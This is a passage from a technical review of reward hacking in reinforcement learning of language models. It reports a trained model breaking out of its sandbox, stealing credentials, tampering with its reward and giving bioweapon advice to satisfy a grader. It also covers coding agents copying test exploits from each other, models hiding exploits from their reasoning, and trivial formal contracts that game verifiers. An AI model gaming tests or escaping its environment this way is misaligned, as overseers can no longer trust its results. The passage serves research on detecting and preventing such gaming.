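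The most severe results come from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model in the same size class as Anthropic's large Opus models on 80 production environments they knew could be gamed. They chose these environments to approximate a training run by a company that had made little effort to prevent gaming.

In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In other tests it tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack. Yet the trained model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the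 current task.

This pattern may explain part of the disagreement. Yudelson and Ivanov also found reward seeking mainly where the model could see or guess how it would be scored. An evaluation made of ordinary conversations could therefore miss a tendency that appears only when there is a score to earn. The pattern can't explain all of the disagreement, because Golechha and colleagues saw misbehavior without an obvious reward, and the severity differed widely between models and training sets.

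### What limits the spread

Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the gaming, making safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*. The last means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate the exploits with breaking rules.

The attempt to reproduce the third measure gave an unclear result. In the UK experiments by Golechha and colleagues, a prompt that invited the model to hack led to the highest average rate of misbehavior, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. One of the researchers later agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to support much of a conclusion.

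Forbidding the behavior didn't work well during training. Partway through one run, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that strongly condemned reward hacking. The hacking rate dropped briefly, then recovered because the exploits still earned reward. A KL penalty can cause a different problem. In the UK experiments with Olmo 32B, the higher penalty made the model more likely to use an exploit without mentioning it in its reasoning.

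A prompt may help more after training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview includes a test with impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by gaming them. According to a summary, *Reward Hacking* (2026), Mythos Preview gamed them in 37.5 percent of cases, and in 20.0 percent when instructed not to. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0 and 37.5 percent. These figures would fit as few as 40 trials per condition. With 40, the models would differ by only three trials without the instruction and seven with it.

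A model can also know how to game a test without being inclined to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models that had supervised training on examples of exploits. When a prompt told them to look for weaknesses, both found about 35 percent of 13 new kinds of weakness. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 percent.

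### Gaming that passes between agents

A model that has never trained on weak tests can learn to game them from one that has. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied this with coding agents that share their work. They first trained small open models on 1,461 programming problems, using test software with the weaknesses described above. The reward was a single pass signal plus a bonus for format.

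Hu and colleagues used a second, stricter test program that never contributed to the reward. They counted a generated program as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak tests and failed the strict ones. This rule excludes correct programs that contain an unnecessary exploit.

Two of the trained models served as sources. One mostly changed how the test software reported failures, and the other mostly ended the tests early. Each source supplied three to ten of its passing programs to another model, which used them as references while solving different problems. The receiving models' parameters never changed.

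The table shows results with the first source. The first two columns give the percentage of programs that were confirmed hacks. The last column gives the percentage of problems on which the model produced a hack after seeing the error messages, counting only problems where the first program failed.

| Receiving model | Three references | Ten references | Ten references, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
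| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24.9 |

Early exits spread less than the reporting exploit. With ten references, they appeared in 18.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's programs and 14.7 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Hu and colleagues think the reporting exploit spreads more easily because it resembles ordinary test setup, while an early exit looks out of place. Most of the smaller open models copied neither exploit, but that may reflect a lack of skill more than caution. GPT-5.5 almost never copied an exploit until its own program had failed, so testing only first attempts would miss most of its copying.

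Exploits can also outlast the agent that introduced them. Suppose a small share x of the programs that agents pass on are hacks, and the next agent sees k of these programs. The chance that it sees a hack is about kx. Let θ be the chance that seeing one hack leads it to produce a hack, and u the chance that it solves the problem honestly when it sees no hacks. The share of hacks among its own passing programs is then about kθx/u. A small share therefore grows from one agent to the next if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

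With five references and a 10 percent chance of copying, the factor is 1.25 for an agent that solves 40 percent of problems and about 0.63 for one that solves 80 percent. Hacks spread more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute them. The experiments fit this. Hacks generally became rarer along a chain of agents on the full set of problems, but they persisted in several chains after the original source had left when the problems were ones that a model solved no more than half the time.

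In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, early exits became more common, and the comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive. After six steps, Hu and colleagues used Gemini's programs as references for other models. Qwen3-235B then produced hacks on 79 percent of the problems it had initially failed, compared with 16 percent when the references came from the original source.

Plans written in plain language can also pass on the hacking habit. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the code and the first source planned the work and could revise its plan after each failure, 41 percent of the problems ended with at least one hack. With an ordinary planner, there were almost no hacks.

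Asking the coding agent to review its own program reduced hacking in every model tested, but most models still produced some hacks. A separate reviewing agent blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when told the program had passed the weak tests. Even the reviewers that caught nearly every hack rejected some genuine solutions.

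## A training run followed through: verified programs in Dafny

A model trained on a program verifier's verdict can't earn full reward for a program that fails on some untested input. It can still earn full reward for a program that does the wrong thing if the formal description of the task is too weak. Tan saw this happen in the first of three Dafny training runs reported in a May 2026 MIT master's thesis.

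In Dafny, each method (a procedure) has a contract. A `requires` clause states the conditions its inputs must meet, and an `ensures` clause states what must be true of the result. For example, a method that adds the numbers from 1 to n might have the `ensures` condition `s == n * (n + 1) / 2`, where s is the sum. The verifier tries to prove this condition for every allowed n before the program runs. For a loop, it usually needs an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that the running total after i passes is i(i + 1)/2. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the `ensures` condition holds. The verifier sometimes fails to prove a true contract, but it should never accept a false one.

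### High reward from weak contracts

The first run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 tasks, with another 265 held back. The tasks came from a collection described in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Bursuc and colleagues built it partly by having language models translate APPS programming problems into Dafny contracts. When they checked a sample of the translated contracts by hand, they found a few with trivial solutions. Each of Tan's prompts described a problem in words, gave the contract, and left the body of the method empty.

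A program earned 0.1 if Dafny could build it with the verifier switched off, and 1 if it also verified. It earned 0 if it changed the contract or used a known way to bypass verification, such as `assume false`, which makes the verifier accept a falsehood, from which it can prove anything.

The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 updates. By update 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on training samples had risen to 0.752. By then the policy had gone through the 618 tasks about 13 times, so Tan interprets the gap as overfitting.

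These rewards are not success rates, although the thesis sometimes presents them as percentages. A reward of 0.581 could mean that 58 percent of programs verified and the rest didn't build, or that 53 percent verified and all the rest built. The difference is small here but matters a great deal in the second run.

Tan then read the outputs for five held-out tasks, which the software had saved at every evaluation. The programs that verified were often very short, and they changed little from one evaluation to the next. For a task called Cowbell Packing, this was enough:

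```
method solve(...) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0    // the only promise
{
  result := 0;           // the whole program
}
```

The verifier is right to accept this program, since zero is not negative. The fault lies in the contract, which says nothing about cowbells.

In a second task, the contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and the prompt included a function of that name with the formula written out. The policy called the function. Tan reasonably counts this as the specification leaking the answer, but it is a milder fault than the first. The formula is a × b − a − b + 1, so a solution that didn't call the function would also be one line long. The policy learns almost nothing from the task, but its program does what the user wanted.

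The third pattern was a drift toward templates that built and didn't verify, which the 0.1 credit rewarded.

Five tasks out of 265 are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from weak contracts. The held-out score doesn't measure this either, because the held-out tasks came from the same translation process and had the same kinds of fault. A policy that learns to try `result := 0` on training tasks will also score well with it on new ones. Running the verified programs on ordinary tests would have given a direct estimate, since APPS supplies tests for its problems and Dafny programs can be compiled to Python.

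### What strict success leaves out

Tan separates two kinds of success. A raw pass is any program that verifies. A strict success must also keep the protected parts of the task unchanged (the method's signature, its types and its contract) and contain no escape hatches. The hack rate is the share of raw passes that are not strict successes:

hack rate = P(not a strict success | raw pass)

If 120 of 200 programs verify and 30 of those 120 changed the contract or assumed something false, the hack rate is 30/120, or 25 percent. Dividing by the number of programs that verify, instead of all programs, keeps the rate from falling just because fewer of the policy's programs verify.

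But `result := 0` is a strict success because it leaves the contract unchanged and uses no forbidden construct, so it doesn't add to the hack rate. The first run's reward already included most of the strict checks, so nearly every program that received a reward of 1 was a strict success, including the ones Tan objected to. Ma and colleagues require the submitted contract to match the given one exactly, and this program would have passed that check too.

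*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two problems verifier integrity (whether the policy can interfere with the check) and specification adequacy (whether the check captures the task). The hack rate measures failures of integrity. Fixing an inadequate specification requires a better contract or some other test of the real goal.

### Fewer, sounder tasks

For the second run, Tan went back to all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the collection and had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each one from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the contract matched the description, how much of the solution the contract revealed, and how hard the task was. The filter kept 1,149 nontrivial tasks whose contracts were reasonably faithful and revealed little of the solution. Only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks survived. The filter also removed easy tasks, so some of the 481 rejected APPS tasks may have had good contracts.

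The run used 919 of these tasks for training and held out 230. Reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at update 120, then fell to 0.097 by update 150. This time the training reward fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting can't explain the decline.

According to Tan, the filter made the reward more faithful but also sparser, because fewer groups of samples were mixed. That explains slow learning but not why a policy that had reached 0.247 would get worse.

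Another possibility is that the policy settled at the build gate. A policy that built every program and verified none would earn exactly 0.1, and the two final rewards are 0.090 and 0.097. But the same rewards would also fit a policy that verified 5 percent of its programs and built about half of the rest. Tan reports only the average reward for this run, and distinguishing these cases would require logging the build rate and the verification rate separately.

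Such a collapse would be less likely in the first run, where a trivial program often satisfied the contract and earned the full reward. After filtering, the same program usually earned 0.1. By the break-even rule, honest attempts are then worthwhile only if they verify at least once for every nine times they fail to build. The untrained model's reward was 0.003, which means almost none of its programs built.

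The thesis abstract describes the 0.097 as a verified pass rate of 9.7 percent. That is only an upper bound, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 9.7 percent.

### Four attempts at each task

In the third run, the model had up to four attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, the next prompt contained the original problem, the latest failed program and Dafny's error messages. A program that verified on the first attempt earned 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter, to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42. A program that built but didn't verify earned 0.1, and one that didn't build earned 0. An answer that wasn't valid JSON, the format in which the model had to return its code, lost 0.1.

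Getting caught changing the contract or bypassing the verifier now scored −0.5. Under the old score of 0, a caught attempt was no worse than a program that didn't build, and cheating had a higher expected reward than a template that reliably earns 0.1 if it escaped detection more than 10 percent of the time. The penalty raises that threshold to 40 percent for a first attempt. It does not apply to programs that exploit a weak contract without altering it.

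Tan also switched to a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Before training, the model verified 5.4 percent of the held-out tasks within four attempts. The rate peaked at 32.5 percent during training and ended at 31.1 percent.

| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, in parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion | 30 billion |
| Tasks | Translated from APPS | Filtered, from eight sources | Filtered, from eight sources |
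| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 | Up to 4 |
| What the results measure | Average reward | Average reward | Share of tasks verified |
| Before training | 0.022 | 0.003 | 5.4% |
| Best | 0.581 | 0.247 | 32.5% |
| End | 0.539 | 0.097 | 31.1% |
| Tasks verified at the end | 49–54% | 0–10% | 31.1% |

(The ranges in the last row follow from the scores of 0, 0.1 and 1.)

Comparing the runs in the table with one another is misleading. The first two used different tasks and answer formats. Between the second and third, Tan changed the model, the training software, the number of attempts, the scores and the measure of success. The third run also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Tan says the improvement from 9.7 to 31.1 percent does not estimate how much error messages contribute. The safest comparison is within the third run, where the same model went from 5.4 to 31.1 percent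 on the same tasks.

Part of that gain came from learning the answer format. About 70 percent of the answers weren't valid JSON at first, but only 1 or 2 percent weren't by the end. If valid answers had verified at the same rate throughout, this change alone would have raised the success rate from 5 to roughly 18 percent. The rest of the gain must have come from better Dafny code.

Improvement followed the order of the gates. Invalid answers disappeared first, then successful builds became common, and verification improved last and by the smallest amount. The share of attempts that built rose from about 5 to 67 percent, while the share that verified rose from between 1 and 2 percent to about 10 percent. The last figure is consistent with the 31.1 percent of tasks solved, because the model made 3.14 attempts per task on average and stopped as soon as one verified.

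The extra attempts contributed very little. Of 320 logged episodes on held-out tasks, 90 ended with a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt. Later attempts succeeded in three of the 233 episodes that began with a failure, and in 14 of 558 such episodes on training tasks.

More often, in 293 of those 558 episodes (52.5 percent), the model's later attempts shrank to empty or nearly empty edits. On one task, FindCommonType, the model first wrote a real loop with a sensible invariant, but Dafny couldn't prove that the invariant held at the start of the loop. The second attempt was an empty pair of braces, and the third and fourth were blank and didn't build.

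Two features of the setup probably encouraged this. The empty braces reached the verifier, so they received the same 0.1 reward as a program one invariant short of a proof. Giving credit for each proof obligation, as Ma and colleagues did, could have distinguished the two. Each prompt also showed only the latest failure, so after one empty answer the model could no longer see the earlier loop and had to repair a blank program.

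The training signal for repairs was also weak. The model made a second attempt only after the first failed, and these episodes usually scored lower than those in which the first attempt verified. Successful repairs were rare, so training had few to reinforce.

One of them shows how the error messages could help the model reach a proof. The task was to find the largest element of an array, and the first program's invariant was too weak to prove the result. Dafny accepted the fourth attempt, in which the model split the claim into two facts: the value occurs in the part of the array already searched, and nothing there exceeds it.

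### When the model writes the contract

In all three runs, the model received a contract and had to write a program. In the reverse task, it receives a finished program and has to write the contract, along with any invariants the proof needs. Strict success no longer offers the protection it did, because there is no given contract to keep unchanged. The contract `ensures true` guarantees nothing about the program, so it verifies for any program that passes Dafny's other checks.

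*Re:Form* trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on this task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had annotated the data, about 20,000 Dafny programs, most translated from Python. The first version of the reward gave credit for valid syntax and for passing the verifier. The models soon learned to drop clauses that were hard to prove and add ones that couldn't fail. One contract stated that −1.111 equals −1.111. Another contained a condition on every item in a list, followed by "or true".

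The researchers therefore added a reward for contracts at least as strong as the reference contract. Dafny itself makes the comparison, through two proofs:

1. Whenever the reference's `requires` clauses hold, the new contract's `requires` clauses hold too. The new contract must therefore cover every input that the reference covers.
2. For those inputs, the new contract's promises imply the reference's promises.

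Suppose a program computes the absolute value of x, and the reference specifies only that the result y is at least 0. The contract `ensures true` fails the second proof. A contract specifying that y is nonnegative and equal to either x or −x passes. A copy of the reference also passes and earns the same reward.

The table shows results, in percent, for the smallest and largest models on 512 held-out programs. Supervised training on example contracts came before either kind of reinforcement learning.

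| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, supervised only | 33.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 billion, reward for verifying | 92.8 | 20.7 |
| 0.5 billion, reward for strength added | 65.8 | 30.1 |
| 14 billion, supervised only | 62.9 | 34.2 |
| 14 billion, reward for verifying | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| 14 billion, reward for strength added | 85.9 | 55.3 |

With a reward for verifying, the smallest model passed the verifier as often as one 28 times its size. It probably wasn't as skilled, because its contracts were much weaker (last column). Adding a reward for strength lowered both models' verification rates but raised their shares of strong contracts by 9 and 18 points.

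The gains partly carried over to harder programs. On 300 programs that chain several functions together, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the strength reward verified 14.0 percent, compared with 8.3 percent after supervised training alone. The share of strong contracts was 7.7 percent, compared with 4.7 percent. The training with the strength reward also used a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output.

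Rewarding verification, the middle gate, made the model explore less. When the researchers removed that reward and kept those for syntax and strength, the model's output passed verification somewhat less often, but the model found more new promises. For more than 17 percent of programs, it found a meaningful promise within 128 tries that the supervised model had never produced, compared with about 8 percent when verification was also rewarded.

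### Testing what a contract rules out

When the reward compares a contract with a reference, improving the contract beyond the point where it is provably as strong as the reference does not increase the reward, even if the reference is weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced this comparison with a count of the wrong behaviors that a contract rules out.

Their software runs the program on several inputs, records the outputs, and has a language model suggest plausible wrong outputs to replace them. Because the program always gives the same output for the same input, it could never produce these altered input-output pairs, and an accurate contract should reject them. One example program returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the right answer is 5, and the altered answers are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For an empty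 array, the altered answer is 99.

The reward has four stages:

| Stage | Credit | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software can extract a Dafny file from the answer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The program verifies against the new contract | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The contract rejects the altered pairs | 0.50 × share rejected | Up to 1.00 |

A contract that covers only non-empty arrays, and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, rejects the answer 3 and accepts the other three answers. It scores 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625. Also requiring the result to be an element of the array rules out 14 and 100, which raises the score to 0.875. A contract that also specifies the result for an empty array scores 1.

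These credits would normally make `ensures true` an excellent stub, because it verifies and earns 0.50, while a serious contract that compiles but can't be proved earns 0.20. If a serious contract earned 0.90 when it verified, it would have to verify about 43 percent of the time to earn more than the stub on average. Huang and colleagues started with models from *Re:Form* that had verified between 34 and 53 percent of similar programs in that work, so the smaller models would have done better with the stub.

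Huang and colleagues foresaw this and gave a score of 0 to vacuous contracts and to answers that changed the program or used `assume`. A filter for obviously vacuous contracts may still miss a disguised one, such as a long condition ending in "or true". A more general defense would be to withhold the credit for verifying until the contract rejects at least one altered pair.

They compared their reward with a *Re:Form*-style reward, which had the same first three stages but gave the last 0.50 only to contracts that matched or exceeded the reference. The table shows the results, in percent, for the best of eight samples from a 7-billion-parameter model on 232 programs not used in training for either method.

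| Training | Verified | Altered pairs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.2 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Reward for matching the reference | 14.2 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| Reward for rejecting altered pairs | 16.8 | 27.0 | 9.1 |

The new reward scored best on every measure, including the one that another reward had trained for directly. The margins are small in absolute terms, with 39 programs verified, compared with 33 and 26 for the other two. But the new reward also led in verification and in rejecting altered pairs at the three smaller model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

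The column for rejected pairs must include rejections by contracts that failed to verify, because with a single sample the same model rejected 24.3 percent of the altered pairs on average while verifying only 10.4 percent of programs. A false contract can reject many pairs, and `ensures false` rejects all of them. When Huang and colleagues removed the credit for verifying and stopped requiring verification before the last stage, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rejected more pairs than any other version (29.4 percent, up from 22.2) but verified less often than it had before reinforcement learning. The last stage makes sense only for contracts that have already passed the verifier.

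A reward for stronger contracts raised the verification rate here but lowered it in *Re:Form*. The length of the programs is a likely reason. When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the contract of the method it calls. If that contract contains no guarantees, the caller's proof may fail. The 232 programs have almost six methods on average, while *Re:Form* made its comparison on programs that mostly have one or two, where a weak contract does little harm.

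One example from Huang and colleagues shows how the reference limits what the reward encourages. A method searches a list for a name and reports whether it found it. The reference contract requires the name to be in the list if the method reports success. It doesn't restrict reports of failure, and it rejects two of the eight altered pairs. The model trained against the reference added a requirement that the method report success if the name comes first in the list. This made its contract stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward, although it rejected only five pairs. The model trained on altered pairs learned to require that the method report success if and only if the name is in the list, and its contract rejected all eight.

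Making the roughly 58,000 tests cost only about $250, but computing rewards took nearly half of the training time, mostly because of the verifier. The method also needs contracts that can be run as code, which excluded 17 percent of the otherwise suitable training programs.

Neither reward checks whether the program does what its author intended. Huang and colleagues take the program's actual behavior as the standard, so a contract that describes a bug exactly can earn the full 1.0, while one that describes the intended behavior fails to verify and earns 0.20. Yet a failed proof can be the most useful result for someone looking for bugs. *Re:Form* tested its trained model on six small programs with hidden assumptions or errors, and Dafny rejected three because the code violated guarantees the model had written. In one, a faulty absolute-value function, the guarantee was that the result would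 never be negative.

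## Detecting gaming and closing the shortcuts

In Tan's second Dafny run, the average reward couldn't show whether the policy had settled at the build gate. The number of samples that stopped at each gate would have shown this, and a cascade produces those counts anyway.

### What to log

At every update, the log should record the share of samples that stop at each gate and the share of groups in which every sample scores the same. If the policy is learning the task, more samples reach the later gates as training continues, but if it is settling on a stub, samples accumulate just after a gate that gives reward.

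A held-out check shows whether a full score reflects real success. The check should use new problems and a different kind of test from the one used for the reward. Tan's first held-out tasks were new but had the same faults as the training tasks.

Tracking output length and similarity takes little compute and gives early warning of gaming. Counting the distinct outputs in each group would have shown the collapse in *RLNVR* as it happened.

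These numbers can show that something is wrong, but someone has to read outputs to find out what. The best ones to read are the top-scoring samples in each group, including groups where every sample failed, because training reinforces them. If a trick appears in 5 percent of full-score outputs, reading 20 chosen at random gives a 64 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and reading 60 gives a 95 percent chance.

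Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, the book recommends checking each component of the reward first and auditing the model's behavior.

| Kind of gaming | Where samples stop | Held-out success | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling on a stub | Just after a gate that carries credit | Flat or falling | Short and alike |
| Defeating the last gate | More reach the full score, often suddenly | Flat or falling | The same trick on many problems |
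| Exploiting weak specifications | More reach the full score | Rises on tasks from the same source only | Very short |
| Collecting repeated bonuses | Fewer episodes finish | Falling | Long, with repeated actions |
| Evading a monitor | The monitor flags fewer samples | Flat or falling | Sometimes longer, with more comments |

The share of full scores also grows when a model is actually learning the task, so the stage counts can't detect the second and third kinds of gaming without an independent check.

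### A cascade built against gaming

AuXSpec, Wang and colleagues' system for training models to write formal specifications, has one of the most thoroughly documented staged rewards. The specifications are in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. The model reads a programming problem with test cases and writes a precondition that defines valid inputs, a postcondition that defines a correct answer, and a second version of the postcondition that Lean can run. The tests include wrong answers, which the specification has to reject. Language models then judge what the tests can't check, such as whether the specification matches the problem.

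The table shows the score for each outcome and the percentage of specification samples that had that outcome over all of training. The remaining samples, about 3 percent, fell under special rules.

| First failure | Score | 27-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Compilation | 0.1 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Results of the tests | 0.2 | 17.0 | 18.1 |
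| Tests differ from the given ones | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Restates an algorithm | 0.1 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Overall quality | 0.4 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| None | 1 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Unlike the scales in earlier sections, this one sometimes gives a lower score to a sample that passes more checks. For a sorting problem, a good specification requires the result to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. A poor one requires the result to equal the output of a sorting algorithm written into the specification. The poor specification compiles and passes the tests, but it is itself a solution, so it is of little use for judging other solutions independently. It scores 0.1, less than a specification that fails the tests.

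Wang and colleagues chose such values by replaying logged samples with one score changed, recalculating the advantages, and checking which failures came out above average. A restated algorithm scored at 0.3 would have had a positive advantage in groups without a full success, but at 0.1 its average advantage was negative in every kind of group. Raising the score for altered tests from 0.1 to 0.2 would have increased the share of test-altering repair samples with a positive advantage from 0.8 percent to 58.3 percent.

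Any designer who saves stage results can do the same replay without another training run. But the replay can't show how the policy would have responded to the other score, because the samples come from a policy trained on the final score.

The staged scores gave many more groups a signal. For the larger model, 91.6 percent of specification groups had mixed scores, compared with 59.4 percent if the same groups had been given a binary reward. For the smaller model, the figures were 91.3 and 50.9 percent. The system divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so small credits have less effect than they would under ordinary GRPO.

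AuXSpec also trains the models to write programs, and one of its partial credits gives 0.5 to a correct but slow program. That is usually below the group average once two of the 16 samples earn full reward. For the larger model, slow programs grew from 14.5 to 67.4 percent of correct programs by about update 100, then fell to 0.4 percent by the end of training, when the smaller model's share was still 30.4 percent. About 72 percent of the smaller model's slow programs were in groups with no fast, correct program, compared with 48 percent for the larger model, so training had fewer chances to discourage them. When slow programs count as failures, the smaller model's success rate on held-out problems falls from 77.1 to 44.7 percent.

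### A rule for each shortcut

Several further rules deal with ways to earn credit without doing the work.

| Shortcut | What it would gain | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that call nothing the model wrote, such as one that checks only `true` | A pass on the test stage | Such tests don't count, and having too few real ones scores 0.1 |
| `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and similar escape hatches | Compiling without the checks that later stages rely on | Scored as a compilation failure, 0.1 |
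| Tests that cannot run | The 0.2 for a test that runs and fails | Scored as a compilation failure, 0.1 |
| Changing a given test | A pass against a different answer | 0.1 |
| Special-casing the test inputs or declaring them invalid | A pass on the tests alone | 0 |
| Returning a repair unchanged | The credit that the failed version had already earned | 0 |

The last rule is necessary because 40 percent of each training batch consists of tasks in which the model must repair one of its own failed outputs. Without the rule, the model could copy a specification that had failed only the quality check and be sure of a 0.4 reward, whereas trying to repair the specification might break it.

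Special-casing and unchanged repairs each appeared in at most 1.4 percent of samples. The rules may still have been needed despite these low rates, since a shortcut that earns no reward is unlikely to become common.

### What the judges caught and what still passed

On 300 held-out problems, the larger model's pass@1 for specifications rose from 18.7 percent after supervised training to 65.7 percent after reinforcement learning, and the smaller model's rose from 10.1 to 58.6 percent. This measurement uses the same kinds of tests and judges as the reward, so Verina, a benchmark that compares specifications with human-written references, is a better check. On Verina, with test cases in the prompt, the larger model rose from 57.3 to 91.9 percent and the smaller from 37.3 to 87.0 percent. Wang and colleagues didn't train a version with a binary reward, so these gains don't show how much the staging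 contributed.

They trained a version of the smaller model without the judges, and it learned to game the last check by restating the given test cases as the specification. By updates 141 to 150, the reward accepted 84.7 percent of the specifications written in training, but pass@1 on held-out problems had fallen to 20.0 percent from a peak of 35.8 percent around update 100. The share of evaluation samples that the judges would reject for restating a solution grew from 1.9 percent at update 50 to 58.8 percent at update 150.

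On Verina, this model passed 88.4 percent of the time with the test cases in its prompt and 52.0 percent without them. The full system at about the same point had a gap of only four percentage points. Comparing a model's pass rates with and without the tests in its prompt is therefore a simple way to detect this kind of gaming.

The timing of the comparison mattered too. At its peak, the version without judges performed slightly better than the full system did at update 140. Anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that the judges were unnecessary.

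Some errors passed even the full set of checks. Two members of the team reviewed 100 accepted specifications without seeing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. They confirmed 90. The other ten all lacked a necessary restriction on the input, such as a range of allowed values or a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. The quality judge had left such restrictions to the precondition without checking them, and only a few tests covered the precondition.

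A proof didn't remove the need for this kind of review. Wang and colleagues proved that the two versions of the postcondition agree for 99.2 percent of the accepted outputs, but both versions can contain the same misunderstanding. Among their 300 reference problems, nine specifications were wrong despite having such a proof. Human review also missed two errors, which were found only during attempts at a proof. In one of them, Lean grouped a formula differently from how it reads, so the formula rejected every answer.

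### Paying secondary credit only for correct outputs

Judges and style checks often measure desirable qualities other than the main goal. *Hard gating* means rewarding these qualities only when the main result is correct. In Sijwali and Saha's full reward, for example, a program that only prints "0" earns 0.36 for running and printing, plus 0.40 for containing nothing insecure. Giving the security score only to programs that pass every test would reduce this program's total from 0.76 to 0.36.

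Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, tested such a gate on math problems that mostly ask for a proof. A language model judges whether the proof is correct against a reference solution and gives the reasoning a rating p from 1 to 5. A correct proof earns 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4), which ranges from 0.7 to 1.0, and an incorrect one earns 0. If the reasoning term were added even for incorrect proofs, a model could earn up to 0.4 by copying the claim it should prove and surrounding it with plausible but invalid steps.

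With this gate, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 45.65 percent of the test problems. A soft gate, which gave incorrect proofs some reward, lowered the result by 4.35 points, and having no gate lowered it by 6.52. The dataset has 151 problems, of which 105 were for training. The percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct out of the other 46, so the differences are only two and three problems.

Tu and colleagues also report that the share of incorrect answers with a high reasoning score was 34.2 percent without a gate and zero with the hard gate. But a gate changes the reward, not the judge's rating. The zero probably means only that those ratings no longer counted, so it isn't separate evidence that the model stopped writing such answers. The gate also depends on another judgment by a language model, and a proof that fools it still earns at least 0.7.

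Gating secondary scores on a binary outcome has the same weakness as a binary reward. If no sample in a group is correct, the gate stays closed and the secondary scores provide no training signal. Verma recommends giving partial credit when the reward stays at zero, and adding a correctness gate later if the policy starts to game a reward with several parts. This order makes sense because the gate is useful only once the policy succeeds often enough to open it.

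### Multiplying scores together

When the main outcome has degrees, multiplication can do the work of a gate. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve the equations of fluid flow, diffusion and similar processes. The reward is:

R = V × R(accuracy) × R(physics)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score is e^(−error/T), where the error measures the distance from a reference solution and T sets how quickly the score falls. The physics score compares how closely the two solutions satisfy the equation. If a program scores 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for physics, averaging the scores would give 0.5, but multiplying them gives 0.09, so doing well on the easier measure can't make up for a wrong answer.

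The physics score also avoids a less obvious shortcut. A program that returns zero everywhere satisfies many of these equations perfectly, so rewarding the closest fit to the equation would favor it. Cai and colleagues instead reward answers whose error matches the reference solution's small numerical error. An answer with no error then scores as badly as one with twice the reference's error.

Programs that run get different scores even when they are poor, so this reward provides a signal where one that required full correctness would provide none. It still provides no signal if no program runs. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model wrote a valid program only 6 percent of the time, so Cai and colleagues began with supervised training on working solvers.

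On a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared V alone with V multiplied by accuracy. Multiplying by accuracy raised pass@1 from 58 to 71 percent on the kinds of equation used in training and from 3 to 10 percent on new kinds. This shows that it helps to reward more than whether the program runs. They didn't compare multiplying the scores with adding them, so only the argument above supports multiplying over adding.

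### Credit that requires evidence

Some outputs are easy to guess. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called ARBITER to decide whether a program is correct and to explain any fault. In the training set, 85 percent of the programs were wrong. If the reward were for the right verdict, a model that always answered "wrong" would therefore receive 0.85 on average.

That is roughly what happened in a trial run. The training reward rose while accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent. The model could run its own tests, but its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. The log should include a count of tool calls for any task that a model can't do well without tools.

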